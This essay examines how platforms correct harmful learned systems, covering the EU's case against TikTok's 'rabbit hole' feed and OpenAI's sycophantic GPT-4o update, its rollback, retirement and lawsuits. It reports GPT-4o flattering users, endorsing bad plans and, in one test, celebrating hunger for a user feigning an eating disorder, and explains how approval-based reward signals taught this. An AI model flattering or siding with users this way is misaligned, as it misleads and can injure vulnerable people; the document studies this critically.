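The European Commission's findings of 6 November are about the ranking itself. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (IP/26/2361), describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to each interaction with more videos of the same kind. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

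*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites officials who said that investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied around 20,000 videos with help from system design experts, psychologists and psychiatrists. An official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". This choice fits the idea of social harm well, because no single video would justify an intervention. Earlier research by Amnesty International had found a similar pattern. In some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026).

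Evidence of this kind can show what the feed recommends, but the Commission has to rely on other research to establish how much worse people feel afterwards. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot manipulate the tests. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results, although TikTok can examine the Commission's file.

To limit repetition, TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, lets users refresh the feed, and provides a "not interested" button. The Commission found that dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing helps only briefly, and that the button stops working after a while. It says the button loses its effect because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's stated wish to see less of something.

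TikTok's formula is not public, but an invented example shows how a feed could keep showing a topic after the user taps "not interested." Suppose the feed gives a video one point per second of predicted viewing and subtracts 5 points if the user has tapped "not interested" on that topic. A diet video that the user has asked not to see, but will probably watch for 20 seconds, scores 15. It still ranks above a cooking video with a predicted viewing time of 12 seconds, which scores 12. Under this formula, the button has the least effect on the topics that a user finds hardest to stop watching.

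The table sorts the Commission's suggestions by whether they would change the core of the system.

| Suggested change | Findings | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disable infinite scroll over time | February | Patch |
| Effective screen time breaks, including at night | February | Patch |
| Adapt the recommender system | February | Redesign, without details |
| Rely more on users' explicit preferences | November | Redesign |
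| Stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations | November | Redesign |
| Make user controls easier to find and use | November | Patch |
| Test the algorithm regularly | November | Investigation |

The request that TikTok stop treating viewing time as a sign of interest is unusually specific, and the Commission could verify the change with its power to inspect algorithms. The change might not end rabbit holes, because TikTok also treats likes as signs of interest, and an unhappy teenager may well like sad videos. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter gives some support to using explicit preferences instead, but that kind of feed may favour posts that agree with the reader and so become repetitive too.

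TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Neither set of findings seems to have led to a decision. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach".

### How much repetition is too much

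TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 recognises the problem under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company rated it as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which it put at medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok partly cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, and Isola points out that removals don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. The assessment also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect.

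TikTok may have much better evidence than this. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after TikTok had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can infer from one death what the changes would have prevented, but TikTok should have been able to learn from a comparison on that scale how much they reduced repetition. If those results were available and favourable, it is hard to see why a risk assessment would rely on removals.

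The Act sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Slaughter and May's *TikTok’s “Addictive Design” Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the February findings, makes this its central objection. The articles on which the Commission relies neither mention nor define addictive design, and the board of national regulators declined in its 2025 report to call any existing practice good. A platform therefore cannot know when high engagement becomes illegal until the Commission tells it. The firm also asks whether the Commission will show that the features cause harm rather than merely accompany it, and whether less intrusive measures would have been enough.

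The housing settlement shows one way to answer the complaint about certainty, but its approach does not fully carry over to feeds. A housing ad has a natural target in the make-up of the eligible audience, while no such target exists for how repetitive a feed should be, because repetition is much of what people want from it. Someone who loves chess may happily watch 50 chess videos in a row.

Numerical limits can also fail to protect the people most at risk. If at most one video in ten can be about dieting, a person who watches 50 videos a day will see no more than 5 of them, but a person who watches 600 could see 60. A daily maximum would protect the second person better, but TikTok would then have to recognise every diet video, and somebody would have to choose the maximum, which research has not yet established.

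A regulator can reasonably require the company to choose a measure, defend its limit and publish the effect. Isola's proposed test of success, whether safeguards reduce how often and for how long people receive harmful sequences, would suit this well. The acceptable level would still be a matter of judgement, but the regulator and the company would at least be judging something they can both count.

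Slaughter and May also object that it is "a major leap" from ineffective safeguards to a redesign of the whole app. The objection is fair for the risk assessment, since the obvious remedy for a bad assessment is a better one, but it is less convincing for mitigation. If the safeguards fail because the ranking keeps favouring the same videos, more safeguards of that kind will probably fail too, and Article 35 expressly mentions adapting the recommender.

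### Civic discourse

The Act covers political harms as well as harm to minors. Article 34 lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and it does not require those effects to be illegal or large. It does not name polarisation, but a ranking that made people markedly more hostile to their opponents would seem to qualify. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) argues that the Act gives the EU its first legal basis to hold platforms to account for how recommenders shape the information environment.

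The Commission has moved faster on protecting minors than on elections. In December 2024 it opened separate proceedings on how TikTok manages risks to elections and civic discourse. RTTNews' *EU Secures TikTok's Commitments On Ad Transparency As Per DSA* reported a year later that the investigation was continuing, and it does not appear to have produced preliminary findings since. Over the same period the Commission issued three sets of findings about well-being and minors against TikTok alone. The second annual report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026) also presents the Act's risk rules as a key safeguard for minors.

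There are good reasons for the difference. Article 28 specifically protects minors and comes with guidance on how to comply, and few people object to limiting how many diet videos teenagers are shown. The evidence on polarisation is also weaker, since experiments with different feeds have found small effects or none. The Commission would have trouble showing that a redesign ordered on that basis was proportionate.

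The Commission would have a better case for ordering tests. Articles 34 and 35 together come close to the duty to investigate that Lantern's developer had before its experiment, and a platform could run the regional tests that outside researchers cannot run. The Commission has not publicly asked for tests like these.

### Too slow, or too powerful

Enforcement of the Act is slow. The Commission took 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision against X in December 2025. At that pace, it would reach a decision on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028, not counting any appeal. A child who was 13 when the proceedings began would then be 17. Dittmer blames a process in which regulators must prove that a company's assessment is inadequate without clear standards having been set first. She wants binding design rules and wants companies to have to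 prove that they comply. Slaughter and May also finds the present standards unclear, though it would be unlikely to welcome her rules.

The Commission has proposed a similar rule in its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" may weaken it, because a platform could give survey answers a tiny weight in its recommendations and claim to comply.

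A common rule would also help with competition. Slaughter and May warn that redesigning TikTok alone could reward rivals that keep the same features, a worry the New Mexico judge shared. The risk is smaller in Europe because the Act already binds every very large platform. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook in July. But platforms whose cases end later would still have an advantage for a year or two.

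Other critics think the Commission already has too much power. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that the Act compels platforms to censor lawful speech, including that of Americans. Commission officials stressed that the rabbit hole case was not about removing content. That answers only part of the concern, because a regulator that influences how often people see lawful videos has some control over speech even if every video stays online.

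How much control this gives a government depends on the change. An instruction to ignore viewing time applies equally to videos about chess, dieting and immigration, so a government could not easily use it to favour its friends. An instruction to show fewer sad videos requires someone to decide which videos are sad, and would probably also limit videos of people describing how they recovered from depression. The danger is greater with political content, because the officials who defined "divisive" would be judging criticism of people like themselves. If the Commission ever takes up polarisation, it should prefer changes that ignore the topic of a post, as Facebook's staff did in their plan for crises.

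The size of the possible fine gives TikTok a reason to negotiate. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. If TikTok agrees to a redesign, it may introduce it only in Europe. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, told Stokel-Walker that different national rules make different versions of platforms almost inevitable. Such differences would be useful to researchers, particularly if TikTok changed the feed in some countries before others.

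### Duties to correct other learned systems

Two further European laws address problems with software after its release. The AI Act of 2024 contains the more direct duty. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 82, national authorities can also demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

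High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and education, but not social media feeds. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final law left them out. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. On that timetable, no provider has to comply yet.

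The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Under the old directive of 1985, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Under the new one, it remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, including those caused by an update or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. These rules suit a feed or a chatbot much better than the American rules, which were written for products like lawnmowers.

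Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. It doesn't give anyone the right to demand a redesign, and a country can't use it to claim compensation because its politics has become more hostile. Courts will also have to decide whether software is defective when the sequence of other people's videos it selects causes harm.

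## The overly agreeable GPT-4o: rollback, correction and retirement

A chatbot writes its own answers rather than arranging what other people have made, as a feed does, so its developer can't point to politicians, publishers or other users as the source of what it tells someone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days, far faster than Facebook corrected its ranking. But the update had exaggerated an existing tendency, which took much longer to reduce and was part of the reason several American states sued OpenAI in 2026.

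Sycophancy like this could be dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test of the April update in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

An answer like that can injure one person, but the social harm is less dramatic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them asked it about quarrels with partners, colleagues and relatives. If it usually tells people that they are in the right, many may become slower to apologise, even though no single conversation looks alarming. This may also affect people who have never used a chatbot, because they don't get the apologies they would otherwise have received.

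### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts, explains that the company uses several weighted reward signals to score a model's replies during further training. These signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

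In a hypothetical example, a user plans to put her savings into a weak business idea and asks for an opinion. One possible reply is frank and the other is flattering. Each reply's total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

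The flattering reply gets the higher total score once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry more than a third of the weight. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot and the main signal still scores the frank reply higher.

These weights, unlike the ranking weights in a feed, act only during training, so correcting them later does not change a model that has already learned to flatter.

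OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published results from repeating the training without the thumbs signal, which would test that explanation. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is consistent with the later account but vaguer. Memory may also have made the sycophancy worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

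### Tests that measured approval

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by hand thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

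OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, so they were little help against a harm that arises when an ordinary person asks for advice and likes the reply.

The A/B test was also badly suited to finding the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn approval will do well on these measures. Facebook had a similar difficulty when it used "meaningful social interactions" both to rank posts and to judge the feed.

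OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust its good metrics or a few colleagues' unease. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Thompson's standard excuses ignorance only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, which seems to count against the company. OpenAI may not have foreseen how bad the update would be, but it knew that models could be too agreeable, was adding a signal likely to strengthen that tendency, and had not built a test for it.

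### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the chatbot's written instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new instructions were a patch, and the rollback was a withdrawal. Both were easy to carry out compared with anything in the Facebook or TikTok cases. OpenAI still had the earlier model, it ran the service itself, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on an update that was at most five days old. This was an easy case of Collingridge's problem because the company learned of the harm while it could still change the system without much disruption.

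But the rollback restored the model users had on 23 April, which was itself rather agreeable, and did not address any harm that model was already doing. OpenAI's staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and that autumn clinicians found that GPT-4o gave many more undesirable replies than a later model.

### What agreement does to people

Experiments since the rollback suggest that milder sycophancy matters too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

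The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

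The experiments measured intentions that people reported soon after a conversation, and someone who feels vindicated in the evening may still apologise the next morning. They also don't show how a year of such advice affects a marriage. They are better evidence about training, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make peace, so training on thumbs-up feedback would have rewarded those replies.

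Political opinions seem to respond in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them about a political topic made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and thought it was unbiased. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to agree or disagree, so an ordinary chatbot probably has a smaller effect. Still, chatbots can polarise people in this way without ranking content or showing them hostile posts.

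Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. A PPC Land article on Florida's lawsuit cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Yes is the right answer to many questions, so measuring sycophancy requires cases in which agreeing is wrong, and this ratio doesn't isolate them.

*ELEPHANT*, another paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025), presented models with the same moral conflict described from each side. In 48% of cases, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong, so at least one of the answers must have been flattery. The researchers also found that the human preference data developers use in training tends to reward this behaviour, which suggests that the problem predates OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and would persist without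 them.

### The longer correction

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models early, and offer a choice of personalities.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI reported that, on questions designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. In a separate post, OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced poor replies during mental health emergencies by more than 25%, and admitted that its safeguards in long conversations needed strengthening. In September it announced two partial fixes: parental controls and a system that would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they reply (*Building more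 helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

The next change to the model itself came in October. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas, had clinicians review them, and trained GPT-5 further with their help. More than 170 clinicians wrote model answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also gives the company's first estimates of how common such conversations are:

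| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Even with April's 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. The first two rows do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people were already troubled when they turned to it. The third is closer to an effect of the product, though a lonely person may become attached to whatever is available.

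OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change these estimates. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are over-attached. A detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will report about 180 people, more than half of them mistakenly. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to correct for this.

It measured the improvement in three ways. The first column below compares the October model with the GPT-5 of 15 August, using estimates from real conversations. For the second column, clinicians compared the October model's replies to difficult conversations with GPT-4o's. The third column gives the share of acceptable replies in an automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

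| Area | Poor replies in real use | Poor replies, rated by clinicians | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | −80% | −42% | 50% to 97% |

GPT-5 was supposed to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but in the August scores it handled emotional reliance acceptably in only half of the hardest cases. OpenAI chose those cases because models tend to fail them, so GPT-5 did much better in ordinary conversations, but replacing GPT-4o had not fully solved the problem.

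The automated test also shows a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings do. On emotional reliance, it implies that failures fell by about 94%, while the clinicians found 42% fewer than with GPT-4o. The methods differ, so the figures need not match, but part of the gap probably arises because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it. The clinicians' ratings are the better evidence, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

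There is little sign that this gain came at the expense of other areas. Most of the other safety scores that OpenAI published with the update rose, and the extremism score fell only from 0.933 to 0.925.

The October work was a redesign because it changed what earned a good score in training. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which makes the change more likely to last. But the work concerned emergencies and unhealthy attachment. It did not measure whether ChatGPT still sides too readily with users in personal disputes, such as a quarrel with a sister, which is the harm Cheng and colleagues found across the industry.

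### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that some users complained that the new model had lost too much personality. Chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore some of it, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) later reported that those subscribers had said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that people had become attached to a model known for trying to please them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, users mourned it on Reddit, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026).

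OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time. It justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The total behind that percentage probably includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o would remain available through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A companion app could therefore keep offering GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

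The protest shows that users lose something when a model is withdrawn, and premise 4 of the argument for redesign has to include that loss. This is true of a person who talks to a chatbot every evening, whether or not the attachment was good for them. Dismissing the complaints as symptoms of the problem OpenAI was trying to correct would be unfair to the novelist who found GPT-4o more helpful for inventing plots. It would also make the company's judgement impossible to challenge, since any objection could count as proof of dependence.

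OpenAI tried to separate warmth from agreement. It credits the protest with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. This approach is attractive if the two qualities can be separated, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) give some reason for doubt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They trained five models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions made more errors and more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A developer might avoid this by rewarding warmth and honesty together, but it would have to test the friendly setting separately to check that only the tone had changed.

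Users' choices can also affect other people. Fortune describes a lawsuit in which lawyers allege that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions about his mother over months of conversations before he killed her and himself. She had never used ChatGPT. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot contributed to her death.

### What the states allege

American officials raised sycophancy with the industry before suing anyone over it. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate but coordinated suits on 14 October.

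The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, arguing that it advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. Most of the examples are individual injuries, though the states also mention damage to critical thinking, which is closer to a social harm.

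Arizona's claims against OpenAI treat the same behaviour in two ways, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. One count accuses the company of hiding its use of "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests, and gives sycophancy as an example. OpenAI could in principle answer that complaint by telling users about the sycophancy. Disclosure would not answer another count, which accuses the company of unfairly designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing. Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance and defective design.

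According to PPC Land, Florida's lawyers treat sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and cite OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that the model had become too supportive. If OpenAI's account is accurate, "designed" overstates its intent in the April update, because the company was aiming for replies that users liked and got flattery as a result. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), from the private suit of Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, also alleges a deliberate choice. Negligence doesn't require a deliberate choice, and it would be enough that OpenAI should have known what its training rewarded and failed to take reasonable care.

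The rollback could matter in such a case because a plaintiff who claims defective design usually has to show that a feasible alternative existed, and OpenAI had one running again within a day. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove fault, since that might discourage companies from making repairs. But they often allow it as evidence that a safer design was possible if the company denies this. It would be harder to settle whether the earlier GPT-4o was itself reasonably safe. GPT-5 is the more useful comparison for that question, although it did not exist when many of the alleged injuries took place.

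OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. A low average does not rule out a small group of heavy users, and OpenAI's own October estimates are the best evidence that such a group exists.

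OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It has a point, since all 11 models in the study by Cheng and colleagues were sycophantic. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, quotes Altman's broader defence that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that she and her colleagues refuse to accept them. Taken literally, her position would rule out cars and medicines. But Altman's argument justifies only harms that can't be separated from the benefits, and a chatbot can help someone write a business plan without praising it.

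The remedies requested are broad and do not focus on sycophancy. Zweifel-Keegan lists civil penalties, data deletion, and orders that could stop tests of advanced AI until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The privacy group EPIC reports that Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, restrict the use of children's data, and stop OpenAI from calling the product safe. California sued in November and also called the company a public nuisance (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, Scripps News, 2026).

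If the states want a less sycophantic chatbot, they would do better to ask for a measurable limit, as the Justice Department did with housing ads. The New Mexico judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms partly because the state's requests were too vague. Pausing tests of future models or banning the word "safe" would not change the current model's replies. Section 230 will probably protect OpenAI less than it protects Meta, because ChatGPT's replies are not other people's posts, though courts have not settled this.

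### When going back is enough

A rollback fulfills a developer's duty to redesign a harmful system if the harm came entirely from the update. If an update had made ChatGPT recommend the wrong dose of one medicine, and the previous version gave the right one, restoring that version would end the harm. OpenAI would still owe the public an explanation and a test to catch the same fault in future, but it would not have to build a new model.

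The April update fits this description only in part. The rollback removed the worst flattery, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly and publishing an unusually frank account. But the older model also tended to flatter users. OpenAI also kept training its models on people's approval, so a later update could bring back flattery that was less obvious and therefore more likely to stay.

OpenAI therefore had to change the training signal, and the evidence supported a duty to do so well before October. By May 2025 it knew of the harm, had identified a probable cause and was the only company that could change it. It did not yet have a tested alternative, and taking a few months to develop one with clinicians seems reasonable. In the meantime, it could reduce the harm through instructions and filters. It is harder to defend releasing GPT-5 in August without first running the tests on emotional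 reliance and mental health that OpenAI ran two months later.

OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction instead of quick approval is an improvement, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The subscribers who fought to keep GPT-4o were satisfied with it in the long term. Measuring satisfaction doesn't distinguish users the chatbot has helped from users who have come to rely on its praise. It also leaves out the other people affected, such as a sister the user is quarrelling with.

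A better signal would have to include more than the user's opinion of the reply. Clinicians' judgements serve this purpose for emergencies. For ordinary advice, a developer could present a model with each conflict from both sides, as in *ELEPHANT*, and lower its score if it tells both people they are right. The developer would also have to avoid producing a chatbot that finds fault with everyone, which would be equally useless and soon abandoned by users. OpenAI was already promising in January 2026 to make ChatGPT less "preachy".

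## Why learned systems are hard to change after release

OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within a week of releasing the flattering update, but it took until October to train a model that handled emotional reliance well. Restoring a saved version is easy, but training one that behaves differently can take months, partly for technical reasons. Companies have an interest in exaggerating those reasons, so this section explains how each obstacle works and what engineers already do about it.

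### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers can often replace one component of ordinary software and leave the rest alone. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why this rarely works with learned systems. They called the problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the model relies on all the others. Changes to the training data and technical settings can have the same effect.

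Suppose a feed's model overestimates the chance of a comment, predicting 4% when the true figure is 2%. Unaware of this, the team that sets the ranking weights tries several values and finds that 5 produces the best feed. Another team later corrects the predictions. Comments now add 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 to a post's score instead of 0.20, so they count half as much even though the weight hasn't changed. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) calls this kind of change a self-defeating improvement, because improving one part makes the whole system worse.

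X's weights depend on its predictions in a similar way, because they multiply predicted probabilities. In August 2026 a report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5. Many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers then added a correction to the code, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). A viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.004% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts only about 0.009. But if a retrained model gave reports twice the probability, the old weight would subtract twice as much, and someone would have to choose a new one.

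Products outside the feed can also depend on its ranking model. Sculley and colleagues warn that other teams may use a model's output without telling anyone, so changing the ranking could disrupt a product that the model's developers don't know about.

*Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how long it takes to change a recommendation system of YouTube's size. Suppose engineers want to predict whether viewers will regret watching a video. They usually have to retrain the main ranking model from scratch, which takes days to weeks. Another model then combines all the predictions into one score, and it needs training examples that include the new prediction. Only the few users in the experiment generate such examples, so collecting enough can take weeks. Before launch, the engineers must also update dozens of other experimental versions of the ranking model,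 which can delay a proven improvement by months.

Their remedy is a small add-on called a light head. It uses what the main model has already learned about viewers and videos, but training it can't alter the main model and so can't damage the existing predictions. A shared settings file adds it to every version of the ranking model at once, and all of them then generate examples for the later stage. At YouTube, this has cut the time needed to test a new prediction from several weeks to days.

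The add-on is somewhat less accurate than a full retraining. Girija and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For clicks, AUC fell from 0.781 with a full retraining to 0.772 with the add-on. For positive sentiment, a much rarer signal, it fell only from 0.9557 to 0.9553. The smaller drop is encouraging for redesigns, which will often rely on rare signals such as survey answers. But the add-on can use only what the main model represents, which years of engagement data have shaped. If training never required the main model to distinguish a friendly argument from a vicious one, the add-on may do so poorly.

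Engineers can also use less elegant remedies, such as keeping a frozen copy of an important input or watching how predictions change for separate groups of users. People can check the results too, but Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, advise against relying on this. They cite research in which people overseeing automated decisions did so correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first.

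### Learning from the old feed

A recommender learns from users' reactions to posts that an earlier ranking selected. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of a news recommender that keeps offering articles similar to those a user has already read. The user then has fewer chances to show interest in anything else, so the next round of training data is narrower.

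A developer may know little about the posts it would like to promote, because the feed has rarely shown them. Suppose 5% of viewers would reply to a new kind of calm political post, but the feed has shown it only 20 times. The chance that nobody replied is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If nobody did, the predicted reply rate may fall so low that the feed stops showing such posts and collects no new data to correct the mistake. The feed has shown insults many thousands of times, so it predicts replies to them accurately. If the developer then changes the ranking weights, the feed will still rank the calm posts using poor estimates.

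Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to reactions that the old ranking made rare:

estimated value of new ranking = average of (reaction × new chance of showing the post / old chance of showing it)

If the old feed showed a post to 2% of viewers and the new one would show it to 20%, each recorded reaction counts ten times in the estimate. The estimate is therefore unreliable when it depends on only a few reactions, and it cannot be calculated when the old feed never showed the post.

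The more dependable remedy is to show some posts partly at random, which Sculley and colleagues also recommend. X already does something similar for newcomers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the August code, reports that the system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place in a feed. A developer could use the same method to learn how people react to calmer posts, though it would sometimes show them something dull.

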